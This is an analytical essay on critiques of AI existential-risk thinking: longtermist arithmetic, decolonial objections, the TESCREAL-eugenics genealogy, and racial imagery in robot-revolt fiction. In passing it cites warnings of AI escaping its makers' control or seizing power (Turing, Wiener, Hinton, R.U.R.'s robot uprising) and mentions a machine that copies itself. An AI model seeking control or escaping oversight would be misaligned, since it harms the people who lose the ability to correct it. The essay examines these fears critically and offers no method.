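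Extinction differs in this respect because it would leave no descendants. Whyte gives a reason to care about that when he describes a practice of deciding what to do by imagining what one's ancestors and descendants would advise. He cites the Anishinaabe word *aanikoobijigan*, which means both ancestor and descendant. People who think this way have obligations to future generations that aren't calculated from the number of future people. Bostrom's grounds for preventing extinction include a similar idea, that we may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us.

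In *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’* (2020), Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury ask whose world popular writers on human extinction expect to end, and conclude that these writers want to secure white futures. One of their examples is a 2008 book chapter by the economist Robin Hanson. He reasoned that a hundred survivors of a global catastrophe could not run an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one. It might therefore make sense, he suggested, to stock underground refuges with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers "disciplined enough to wait peacefully". Mitchell and Chaudhury read this as a proposal to imprison and enslave people of colour for the sake of whiteness. Hanson replied in *Bizarre Accusations* that he had meant to hire these people, and asked how repopulating the world with people of colour would promote whiteness.

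Hanson's side of this exchange is stronger. "Disciplined" most naturally describes people with self-control, and an accusation about motive needs more support than a hostile reading of one word. A milder criticism is fair, because the passage Hanson reproduces treats foraging as the first step back to industry and never considers whether the surviving foragers would want to go back.

Talk of the world's end is not limited to one race or class. Whyte quotes Larry Gross, who writes that Indians "survived the apocalypse". *Apocalypse from Below* counts Mitchell and Chaudhury among the critics of apocalyptic politics, but describes other theorists who have spent the past decade trying to reclaim that politics.

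Singh and Vale apply this argument to AI in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, part of the AI Now Institute's lexicon of alternative accounts of the technology. They contend that people in the Global South already face dangers "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to those in the existential-risk literature. They point to autonomous weapons deployed in Libya, chatbots that threaten call-centre jobs in the Philippines, and the mining and electronic waste on which the industry depends. They argue that whether a hazard is existential depends partly on how exposed and vulnerable people are, so existential hazards can differ from place to place.

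These examples show serious harm, but not harm on the scale of extinction. A call-centre worker who loses her job may lose her livelihood, while extinction would kill her and everyone else. Some of the disagreement is about the word "existential". In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a later chapter of *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods use it as Simone de Beauvoir and Frantz Fanon did, for the lived experience of particular people, which racism can threaten. Bostrom uses it for the existence of humanity as a whole. Both uses are legitimate, but a harm can be existential in the first sense without being as large as one that is existential in the second.

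Singh and Vale are more persuasive when they use Bostrom's own categories against him. They say that if humanity controls superintelligent AI but causes ecological collapse and widespread misery in vulnerable populations in the process, this should count as a flawed realization, his term for a future in which humanity reaches technological maturity and wastes it. Bostrom would agree only if the damage were permanent and destroyed most of the value that the future could have held. When value is simply added up, trillions of happy lives can outweigh a permanent underclass of billions, so such a future would count as a success. He does allow that a future might lack some crucial ingredient other than happiness. Justice could be that ingredient, but only if someone decides to include it.

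### What the arithmetic seems to permit

Adding up lives is also how longtermists arrive at the priority that critics find most alarming. Bostrom sets out the argument on three simplifying assumptions: lives usually have positive value, which can be summed; it makes no difference when a life takes place; and it makes no difference whether the person already exists. Suppose that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. That gives 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. One millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸, so reducing the risk of extinction by that much is worth

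10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or 100 million.

Bostrom considers this conservative because it leaves out space travel and minds that run on computers. Including them, he estimates 10⁵² possible lives. Even if that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point is worth 10³⁰ lives. (He gives 10²⁰, apparently by mistake, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.) He writes that one might therefore argue that the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion people for certain.

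Bostrom also quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the opposite, because only the second war would prevent all later human history.

The case of a donor with $1 billion illustrates why critics think this licenses neglect. If saving a life in a poor country costs $5,000, the money would save 200,000 people. On Bostrom's lower figure, a project to prevent extinction does equally well if it reduces the risk by two billionths of one percentage point, an effect too small for anyone to detect or rule out. By this calculation, almost any project that its backers sincerely believe in will outweigh the 200,000 lives, and so will almost any salary or conference the project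 needs.

Torres, who once defined existential risk in terms of the cosmic resources that humanity might fail to exploit, is now the best-known critic of this reasoning. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, Torres warned in Salon (2022) that longtermism could be used to "justify" much worse things than the fraud of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had set out to get rich so that he could give to charity. Torres distinguishes a moderate longtermism, which the philosopher William MacAskill defends, from a radical kind. The moderate view makes the far future one priority among several, whereas the arithmetic, taken at face value, makes it the only one.

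Bostrom does not take the calculation entirely at face value. He calls his principle of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe a rule of thumb, since there are clearly other moral ends. But on the same page he says that altruism is too scarce to fritter away on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", and a reader who has just followed the calculation could easily conclude that malaria prevention is one of them. A better reason for restraint is that nobody can estimate effects as small as two billionths of a percentage point. A project that might lower the risk by that much might just as easily raise it by the same amount, so it is unclear whether the enormous number is multiplying a benefit or a harm.

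The most disputed passage in this literature is in Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Beckstead suggested that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country. He reasoned that rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more, so saving lives there might do more for the distant future through indirect "ripple effects". He acknowledged that the two lives matter about equally by ordinary humanitarian standards. Bostrom's 2013 paper makes a similar point without comparing countries, stating that the indirect effect of saving a billion lives on existential risk, good or bad, almost certainly outweighs the direct benefit.

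Critics who quote Beckstead's sentence alone make it sound as if he thought rich people were worth more in themselves, which he did not claim. His comparison also assumes that other things are equal, and they are far from equal. If saving a life costs $5,000 in a poor country and $1 million in a rich one, the ripple effects of saving a life in the rich country would have to be 200 times as valuable before a donor should prefer it.

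The context does not answer the decolonial objection, however. Productivity is low in many countries partly because colonial powers took their wealth and labour. Ranking lives by their economic ripple effects therefore gives people a weaker claim to rescue because others have already wronged them. This standard favours Wynter's bourgeois Man. A longtermist can avoid this result by limiting what the calculation may decide, but must justify those limits on other grounds.

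Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School for Social Research, would not be satisfied with such limits. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, she describes longtermism as an outgrowth of effective altruism, which originally focused on poverty in the Global South and on farm animals. Her complaint already applied to that earlier programme. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* quotes her charge that effective altruists end up "perpetuating the institutions that reliably produce the ills they address", because they see attacking the causes of suffering as less efficient than relieving it. In April 2026 she gave a talk about her own profession, titled *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*.

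Effective altruists can reply that their method favours political reform wherever reform does more good. In practice, donors can estimate the benefit of a mosquito net much more easily than that of a change in trade rules, and they tend to fund work whose benefits are easier to estimate. Longtermists cannot easily cite this difficulty as a reason not to fund reform, since they already fund work whose effects nobody can measure.

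### The case without future people

None of this affects a simpler argument, which is that extinction would kill everyone, including the people on whose behalf the critics speak. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a 1% risk of extinction amounts to 82 million expected deaths, most of them in Asia and Africa, where most people live. That figure averages a 99% chance that nobody dies this way and a 1% chance that everybody does. Lowering the risk from 1% to 0.9% would save 8.2 million lives in expectation.

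Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley developed this alternative in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes? Longtermism's Limited Role*. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies far more spending on catastrophe prevention than governments undertake, even counting only benefits to people now alive. In their view, the longtermist argument goes too far because it would demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation, which a democratic government cannot ask for. They think a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk by almost as much as a longtermist one.

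Reducing extinction risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives if future people count, but 82 if they do not. If only present people count, the imaginary donor's project has to lower the risk by about 0.0024 percentage points to match saving 200,000 lives, which is more than a million times the earlier threshold. A good project may still achieve that, but its backers have to give some evidence that it works, and a project to reduce present harms can be the better choice.

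Jecker, Atuire and colleagues would still object to settling the matter this way. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, they accept that future people count, but insist that "ethics is about more than doing the math" and want priority for ensuring that people now alive can lead minimally good lives. Their objection has some force even when the calculation includes only the living. Expected deaths are useful for deciding how to spend a prevention budget, but if a biased system denies a woman a loan, the company that built it owes her redress however likely extinction is.

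### Who decides what humanity could become

Once longtermism is set aside, critics have little reason to deny that extinction would be a catastrophe. They have more reason to object to Bostrom's second clause, which concerns humanity's potential. If every nation voted to keep roughly today's technology forever, and everyone were fed, housed and free, the 2013 definition would still class the result as permanent stagnation, which Bostrom describes as comparable in seriousness to extinction. Schuster and Woods find it astonishing that merely remaining human could be an existential threat. Sharing their astonishment doesn't require feminist or decolonial theory, but people whom colonizers once classed as backward have particular reason to be suspicious when someone else defines maturity.

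Bostrom's best answer is that we do not yet know what a good future looks like, so we should keep our options open and let wiser successors choose. He imagines a reliable genie that grants humanity one wish, and warns that even a future everyone agreed on might turn out to be a terrible mistake. He is right that people are fallible. But this also means that even unanimous consent is not enough to show that a future is acceptable, and Bostrom does not say who could overrule a unanimous choice.

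Torres argues in Salon (2023) that believers in the TESCREAL ideologies fear general AI but also need it to build their techno-utopia. Yet Bostrom's framework gives them no reason to hurry. He writes that a delay of even several million years on the way to the best use of the cosmos would be "brief", so by his reckoning a long pause in AI development would lose almost nothing. Only a permanent ban might count as a catastrophe. People who want powerful AI soon therefore need a different argument, such as the prospect of cures for those who are ill now.

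The critics' own visions of the future are no more representative. A contributor to *The Phil Torres essay in Aeon attacking longtermism*, a discussion on an effective altruist forum, observes that Torres opposes longtermism from another minority morality, more common among academics than in the general public. Torres had blamed a capitalist view of nature for the environmental crisis, and the contributor doubts that most people, especially in the Global South, would welcome the radical changes this implies. The doubt is reasonable, though neither Torres nor the contributor had asked people what they wanted. Cremer and Kemp raised the same problem for their whole field, asking how it could include the diversity of human preferences and visions of the future.

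Researchers could avoid the dispute by dropping the reference to potential and speaking only of extinction. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) does this for the purposes of a review, setting aside irrecoverable collapse and "more esoteric dystopian scenarios". But the critics have most cause to fear some of those scenarios. A definition limited to extinction would exclude a government or company using AI to rule everyone else permanently, because humanity would survive. Whyte's description of his own people suggests rewording the second clause as a permanent and drastic loss of people's collective power to govern their own lives. That would cover permanent rule by machines or their owners, but it would not count a free people's decision not to settle space as a catastrophe.

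## The historical case: general AI and eugenics

Bostrom's idea that humanity fails if it never outgrows its present form was already popular among the futurists he corresponded with as a student in the 1990s, and Gebru and Torres think it is much older. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal First Monday in April 2024, they trace the ambition to build general AI to the British and American eugenics movement. They coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for Truthdig.

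### From Galton to DeepMind

Gebru and Torres first object to artificial general intelligence (AGI) on engineering grounds. Companies are spending vast sums on it, yet nobody agrees on what it is. Globaïa's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which follows their paper closely, quotes rival definitions, including OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Engineers can test a bridge because someone has specified the load and weather it must withstand, but a system meant to do everything has no such specification, so Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can properly test it for safety. They then ask why so many researchers treat AGI as an obvious goal, and look for the answer in history.

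Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock by selective breeding. Eugenicists ranked people by supposed hereditary worth and wanted those ranked highest to have more children and those ranked lowest to have fewer. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, many of them poor or disabled women. Gebru and Torres distinguish this first wave from a later one based on new technology, in which parents would select or edit embryos and adults would enhance themselves.

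The biologist Julian Huxley links the two periods. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, writing that "the human species can, if it wishes, transcend itself". He was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, as Globaïa notes. From 1988 the philosopher Max More organised the extropians, futurists based mainly in California who hoped to escape ageing and death and eventually leave the Earth. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is now best known for predicting that AI will kill everyone, both wrote on their mailing list. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, which at first aimed to build a superintelligence and later worked on the dangers of superintelligence. The founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through the institute's annual conference.

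The acronym lists seven movements, roughly in order of appearance.

| Movement | Central idea | Associated figure |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. | Julian Huxley |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and lifespan should expand without limit, through science and individual freedom. | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | Machines will soon surpass human intelligence and transform the world abruptly. | Ray Kurzweil |
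| Cosmism (modern) | Humans should merge with machines and spread through the universe. | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason and decide better. | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do as much good as they can. | William MacAskill |
| Longtermism | Improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. | Nick Bostrom |

Rationalism here means an online community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing, and has little to do with Descartes.

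Gebru and Torres group the seven ideologies together because the same people founded or led several of them and the later movements grew partly out of the earlier ones. They also see a shared story in which technology will either create a utopia of enhanced or digital people or destroy humanity on the way. They find in these movements the eugenicists' preoccupation with intelligence as a measurable quality that makes some people more valuable, along with racist, sexist and ableist attitudes. They do not accuse everyone in the field. Globaïa points out that the claim concerns what drives the race to build AGI, and that many people who work on AI are unaware of these ideologies.

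"The TESCREAL Bundle" concludes that researchers should give up on AGI and build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test. The case for this recommendation does not depend on the history of eugenics. It is hard to follow in practice because companies have already released general-purpose models. Testers check these models for particular dangers, such as help with hacking, but they cannot rule out dangers that nobody thought to look for.

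### Builders and warners in one bundle

Torres groups people who want AGI as fast as possible with people who fear it will kill us all. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* presents Torres's defense of this seemingly perverse grouping, which is that both camps have common origins. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about the paper on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR, quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists and effective accelerationists, who want to speed AI up, have "more or less identical" visions of the future. Torres adds in *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, that people who need AGI for their utopia want it both soon and under its builders' control.

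The companies' history gives this some support, because people who feared an AI race helped to start it. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic cited the dangers of advanced AI as a reason to develop it themselves, and effective altruist money helped them. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX later put about $500 million into Anthropic.

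In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, grants that Torres has noticed something real. Brennan compares Yudkowsky with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delaying AI causes deaths. The two agree on little, but both assume that AI is among the most important technologies in history and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan likens them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

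However, the shared origins of Yudkowsky's and Andreessen's views don't help a lawmaker who has to choose between Yudkowsky's indefinite pause and Andreessen's acceleration. Torres has called for a moratorium, perhaps a permanent one, and so is much closer to Yudkowsky on policy than either is to Andreessen.

### What the documents show

The evidence for this genealogy is strongest where there are written records. In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres describes finding an email Bostrom sent to the extropians' list in 1996, as a 23-year-old graduate student. In a discussion of blunt speech, Bostrom wrote that Black people were more stupid than white people, said he believed it, and used a racial slur.

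Bostrom published an apology in January 2023, after hearing that someone was searching the archive. He called the email disgusting and said it did not represent his views, then or now. He deplored unequal access to education and health care, but left it to others to debate whether genes contribute to group differences in cognitive ability. He denied supporting eugenics "as the term is commonly understood". The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words, and many critics thought his silence on the genetic question spoiled the apology. Oxford University investigated and, according to Bostrom, concluded he was not a racist and the apology was sincere.

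The email is evidence about one influential man and what he felt able to write to that list. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks is better evidence about the field, because it lists "dysgenic" pressure as one of those risks. Less intelligent people might have more children until an advanced society could no longer sustain itself, which early eugenicists had also feared. Bostrom included this risk even though he didn't think it would matter in practice, since evolution is slow and IQ scores had been rising. In 2014 he and Carl Shulman estimated that parents who chose the most promising of ten embryos could raise their child's expected IQ by about 11.5 points.

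Some people who fear AI now propose genetic enhancement as a defence against it. Mother Jones' *Creating baby geniuses to thwart the AI threat?* (2026) profiles the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). He concluded that nobody, himself included, was clever enough to make superintelligence safe. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to advocate editing human embryos, hoping that some of the resulting children would grow up to be clever enough. He puts the chance that AGI turns on humanity by 2050 at around 20%, which he thinks leaves time for the children to reach adulthood.

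He argues from the danger to the remedy, so someone could accept his 20% estimate and still find the remedy foolish or repugnant. But the case is hard to dismiss as guilt by association, because he himself connects AI risk with breeding for intelligence.

Whether to call this eugenics depends on what was wrong with eugenics. Transhumanists usually say it was coercion, and point out that they would leave the choice to parents. Many disability scholars answer that a society can rank lives without forcing anyone, since parents choose under pressure from employers, schools and their neighbours' prejudices. On their view, a programme to produce cleverer children still ranks lives, even without coercion. Benson-Tilsen's project counts as eugenics on the second view but not on the first, so people who agree on the historical facts can still disagree about whether the word applies.

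### Where influence is inferred

Shared membership and money show that influence was possible. In 2024 The Guardian reported on a conference in Berkeley, held at a former hotel that rationalists and effective altruists use for their events. A self-described "liberal eugenicist" attended, and the newspaper linked several speakers to racist or misogynistic ideas. Organisers are responsible for whom they invite, but it would be unfair to assume that a malaria researcher who went for another session shared those views.

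The steps from Huxley to the extropians, and from them to today's AI laboratories, rest more on inference. The critics did not invent the link, since transhumanists themselves claim Huxley as an ancestor, as Bostrom did in a 2005 history of the movement. But Huxley also influenced other movements. He helped found the World Wildlife Fund, and in 1935 he co-wrote a book attacking Nazi race theory. His role in conservation doesn't make it eugenic, because conservationists today don't need his views on heredity. Whether AI is eugenic likewise depends on whether the people building it today need those views.

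The idea of general machine intelligence also has sources outside the TESCREAL bundle. In 1955, before Huxley published his essay on transhumanism, John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. The philosopher Seth Lazar made a related complaint in 2026, calling the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and saying that it ignores the many strands of AI's history that do not fit it. Torres replied that polemic is in the eye of the beholder, which does not address the Dartmouth proposal. Gebru and Torres could plausibly argue that the extropians revived an ambition most AI researchers had set aside by the 1990s, but that would make eugenics one of several influences on the field.

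Silva and Oduro also infer from the genealogy why safety papers so rarely mention race, writing that the omission is no accident and follows from the community's intellectual roots. Their count of papers cannot establish that cause, and one of their own examples is evidence against it. They quote Hinton calling superhuman AI "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", but he reached that view after a career in neural networks, with no background in any of the seven movements. If outsiders rank the dangers in the same way, the community's intellectual roots cannot be the whole explanation.

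### Is it a conspiracy theory?

The angriest reply came from the left, in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), by the sociologist James Hughes and the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh. Hughes is an interested party, as he runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which he founded with Bostrom. The paper accuses the critics of imagining a single reactionary bundle "promoted by a cabal of Silicon Valley elites", when the seven philosophies contradict one another and have supporters across the political spectrum. It calls for a left-wing futurism that corrects the flaws in these philosophies and keeps the hope of liberation through technology. Hughes and Sennesh later discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what might replace it in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025).

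The idea of changing the human body also has a left-wing history. J. D. Bernal, a communist physicist, imagined space colonies and mechanical bodies in 1929. In *The Dialectic of Sex* (1970), the feminist Shulamith Firestone hoped that artificial wombs would free women from childbearing. Haraway, whose idea of situated knowledge critics often use against AI forecasters, also wrote "A Cyborg Manifesto", which urged feminists to take up science and technology instead of retreating to nature. A history that runs from Galton to Silicon Valley and leaves these people out makes wanting to change the human body look like a right-wing idea. But many British socialists supported eugenics too, so having left-wing origins doesn't clear the idea of a connection to eugenics.

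The charge of "conspiracy theory" doesn't fit the paper itself, because conspirators act in secret and Gebru and Torres cite published manifestos, open mailing lists and announced grants. It fits better when people use the TESCREAL label so loosely that nothing could count against it. If they treat agreement between two technologists as evidence that both belong to the bundle, and a furious quarrel as evidence only that the bundle has two wings, then no observation could show that the two don't belong together. Other writers have since applied the acronym to investors in psychedelic medicine. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist website LessWrong, complained: "I've never in my life met a cosmist; apparently I'm great friends with them."

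Some critics of AGI talk share part of this worry. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), which questions the assumptions behind such talk, warns that AGI's sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

### Brennan's defence

Brennan's main complaint is also that Torres assumes too much uniformity. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets, but Brennan says that Torres writes as if accepting one of these ideas meant accepting all of them. Much of the essay then discusses the alarming thought experiments that Torres quotes, including the question of whether a tiny reduction in extinction risk could justify many certain deaths. Philosophers of every school invent repugnant cases to test principles. Brennan argues that effective altruists treat the extreme conclusions as paradoxes to solve, and that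 in practice their large funders divide money between present and future people.

This is a good answer to the charge that longtermists are about to sacrifice the living, but it explains less well where the limits come from. Brennan admits that members talk of "getting off the crazy train" before the arithmetic leads to monstrous conclusions, that they find it hard to give a principled reason for stopping at one point and not the next, and that they grow uncomfortable when asked.

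Brennan argues that the disagreement is over facts. Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand. A longtermist who thought climate change was the largest threat would have reason to consider banning aeroplanes for a while, and, on Brennan's account, longtermists campaign about AI instead only because they think it is more dangerous. "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it", Brennan writes. That goes too far, because two people with identical probabilities will still set different priorities if only one of them counts people who might never be born.

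Brennan also criticizes Torres's own 2021 suggestion of slowing or completely halting technological innovation. Brennan replies that for most of history only half of all children lived to 15, compared with 96% today, and asks what a society that had given up controlling nature would do about premature babies. Brennan allows that Torres may have meant something milder. Even so, showing that an alternative is unattractive does not defend the view it was meant to replace. Brennan writes mostly about Torres's solo essays and says little about the eugenics genealogy.

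### Warnings from outside the seven movements

The most obvious problem with the genealogy as an explanation of why people fear AI is that so many of those people came from outside the traditions it traces. Hinton and Bengio spent decades working on neural networks and began to warn of extinction only around 2023, when language models improved faster than they had expected. The warning has also spread to politicians. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, from November 2026, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, cites Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, and that the Arizona congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to ban superintelligence.

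Although Hinton is an outsider, his warning can't be counted as wholly independent, because his fear of a machine that seeks control in order to reach its goals resembles what Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been writing for years. But the idea is older than their work, and its earlier proponents did not rely on eugenics to argue for it. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that the purpose we gave it is the one we really want.

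### Testing the inherited assumptions

Other histories of the same beliefs trace them to different sources. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, an October 2026 interview by Hedges, the historian Jill Lepore connects the views of Silicon Valley's elite to science fiction and to the technocracy movement of the early twentieth century, which wanted engineers to govern. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council identifies the pattern of religious apocalypse, in which upheaval comes before paradise. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on an effective altruist forum, applies the same method to the critics and traces their rhetoric to a twentieth-century theological quarrel about the millennium. Several of these accounts could be true together. Finding a resemblance between two sets of ideas is much easier than showing that one would have been different without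 the other.

Even proving that a belief descends from eugenics would not settle whether it is true, and to assume otherwise is the genetic fallacy. Galton developed the statistics of correlation while studying heredity, and his disciple Karl Pearson, a founder of modern statistics, held a chair of eugenics in London. Researchers who measure racial bias in algorithms use Galton's and Pearson's methods every day. We know the methods work because people have tested them without relying on either man's beliefs about race.

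The history is a good guide to where to check for the influence of eugenics on AI research. The most likely inheritance is the idea of intelligence as a single quantity, on which a person, a mouse and a machine each have a score. In 2023, Microsoft researchers who saw "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 took a definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 psychologists, published during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*. The statement also reported average IQ differences between racial groups. Few computer scientists would have known where the definition came from, so it is useful that Gebru and Torres point it out.

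A machine that could break into computers, persuade people and copy itself would be dangerous whether or not those abilities add up to one thing called intelligence. The warning about AI can therefore be made without a single scale of intelligence, by naming the specific abilities that would be dangerous. Without that scale, though, there is less reason to assume that a system which is better at some tasks will soon be better at all of them, and forecasts that depend on this assumption should be less confident. Removing "dysgenic" pressure from Bostrom's list would not change the entry on AI.

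Whether trillions of digital people would be a wonderful thing affects whether building AGI is worth the danger, but not whether a machine will escape its makers' control. Someone who expects paradise from AGI may accept a risk that would be absurd to anyone else. A reader persuaded by Gebru and Torres that this paradise is a eugenic fantasy therefore has one less reason to let the companies take a 10%, or even a 1%, risk of killing everyone.

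## Race and gender in stories of machine revolt

Several scholars, including Lepore, trace Silicon Valley's beliefs to science fiction. Others argue that writers based the fear of rebellious machines on older fears of slaves, workers and foreigners.

### Robots and slaves

Čapek's *R.U.R.*, which opened in Prague in January 1921, is named after Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that makes workers out of artificial flesh. The word "robot" comes from *robota*, meaning forced labour, which Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’* traces to a root meaning "slave". Serfs in the Czech lands owed this labour until 1848, so some of Čapek's audience probably had grandparents who had done it.

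Helena, who wants freedom for the robots, has one called Radius put in the library so he can learn everything. He decides he needs no master and adds, "I want to be master over others." She saves him from the mill where the company destroys faulty robots, and he later leads the revolt that ends humanity's rule. But the people in the play are doomed before the revolt because they can no longer have children. Jordan reads the play as an attack on mechanisation and on an efficiency movement that ignored much of what makes people human.

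In her chapter *Enslaved Minds*, Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about science, compares Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, the film *Blade Runner* and Jo Walton's Thessaly novels with the history of slave revolts. She observes that people have usually lived in ease by exploiting the labor of an underclass. Enslaved people were right to rebel, so a machine with a mind might be right to rebel too. If so, an audience that simply fears the robots has taken the masters' side. Čapek encourages this by setting the crucial scenes among the company's managers as they wait in a house that the robots have surrounded.

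Glass Bead's *Machines and the Ethics of Miscegenation* makes the stronger historical claim that the genre grew directly out of nineteenth-century fears of slave reprisals, colonial resistance and labour revolt. The American evidence for this is good. Around 1930, an engineer exhibited "Rastus Robot", advertised as a mechanical Negro, and posed with it for a photograph re-enacting William Tell. The historian Dustin Abnet, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, found that in the most common robot story in American science fiction of the 1920s and 1930s, white men regained authority over robots "who should be their slaves".

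The case for a racial reading of *R.U.R.* itself is weaker. Čapek wrote the play three years after the Russian Revolution, in a country whose forced labourers had been white serfs, so a workers' uprising is the more obvious model.

### Why imagined machines are white

If robots stand in for slaves, it is odd that so many of them look white. In *The Whiteness of AI*, Cave and Dihal (2020) looked at humanoid robots, chatbots and voice assistants, stock pictures, and film and television. When they searched Google Images for "artificial intelligence" on 13 April 2020, the top results included two pictures of human hands and two of humanoid robots, all white. Other top results showed brains and circuits, which were too abstract to have a race. Their examples from film include the Terminator, RoboCop, the artificial humans in *Blade Runner* and Ava in *Ex Machina*. Hispanic people make up 18% of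 the American population, but the only Hispanic robot they could find was Bender in the cartoon *Futurama*, whose voice actor is white.

Cave and Dihal offer three explanations for why AI is portrayed as white. The first is that white designers treat whiteness as the default and don't notice that they have chosen it. Cave and Dihal think this is insufficient, because the same industries have often given aliens other races. Ming the Merciless, the emperor in Flash Gordon, is an East Asian stereotype from 1934. Their main explanation, which draws on Wynter's account of the human, is that Western culture has long credited white people with intelligence, professional skill and power, so people imagine a machine with those qualities as white. They also suggest that white robot servants let white people imagine a life of leisure without the women of colour who now do much of the cleaning and caring.

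Cave and Dihal argue that when white people imagine superior beings overtaking them, they picture superlative versions of themselves, such as Arnold Schwarzenegger, because they can't imagine Black machines surpassing them. This would explain why the rebels are white even in *Blade Runner*, which Dihal reads as a story of slave revolt.

Ming is also a problem for this argument. His creators imagined an East Asian conqueror with advanced weapons, and Sax Rohmer's novels had already made Fu Manchu, another East Asian villain, a scientific genius. White audiences could evidently fear being outwitted by people they despised. The argument is more plausible for Black characters, whom white writers rarely cast as masterminds.

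The evidence is also selective. Cave and Dihal chose their own film examples, and they say openly that their method is interpretive. Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) objected to their paper on the grounds that the essence of AI is the automation of mathematics and logic, which is true but does not explain how AI is pictured. In *More than Skin Deep* (2021), the philosopher Shelley Park called for more attention to gender and to the different ways in which designers and film-makers portray machines as white. Cave and Dihal replied in *Race and AI* that portrayals can be varied without being diverse, since white machines get a broad range of roles and machines of colour get a few stereotyped ones. *Ex Machina* fits this description, as its East Asian android is a silent servant. But if white machines support the theory and non-white ones count as stereotypes, very little could refute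 it. A fairer test would have people who don't know the theory classify the roles in a large sample of films.

### How people react to a robot's colour

Experiments provide firmer evidence that people assign race to machines. In 2018 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues recoloured photographs of Nao, a small humanoid robot, to match the skin of Black and white people in stock photographs, and asked participants what race the robot was. Cave and Dihal report that between 53% and 70% gave the race that matched the colour, while 7% to 20% chose "does not apply". Because the researchers asked about race, these figures may overstate how often people would think of a robot's race unprompted.

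A second measure avoids this problem. In a video game that psychologists devised in 2002, players must shoot armed figures and spare unarmed ones. Players shot armed Black men faster than armed white men, and spared unarmed white men faster than unarmed Black men. Bartneck's team put the recoloured robots into the game and found a similar bias. A 2019 follow-up, partly by the same researchers, found the bias again, but it disappeared when they added a brown robot to the black and white ones. If the bias depends on there being only two colours, it may not occur outside the laboratory.

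These results are most relevant to designers of police or security robots. They have little bearing on fear of superintelligence, which needs no body. They are also somewhat at odds with the idea that the machine people fear is white, because players reacted to the darker robot as the more dangerous one. Perhaps players expected it to be violent, whereas a film audience expects a white machine to win.

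### "White crisis" and the race with China

Syed Mustafa Ali, who studies race and computing at the Open University, connects existential risk with what he calls "white crisis", which Cave and Dihal describe as the belief that "inferior" races will overwhelm white people by having more children. In a 2019 article, Ali argued that apocalyptic talk about AI is entangled with that belief, and that both are best understood as a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for preserving white dominance when others contest it.

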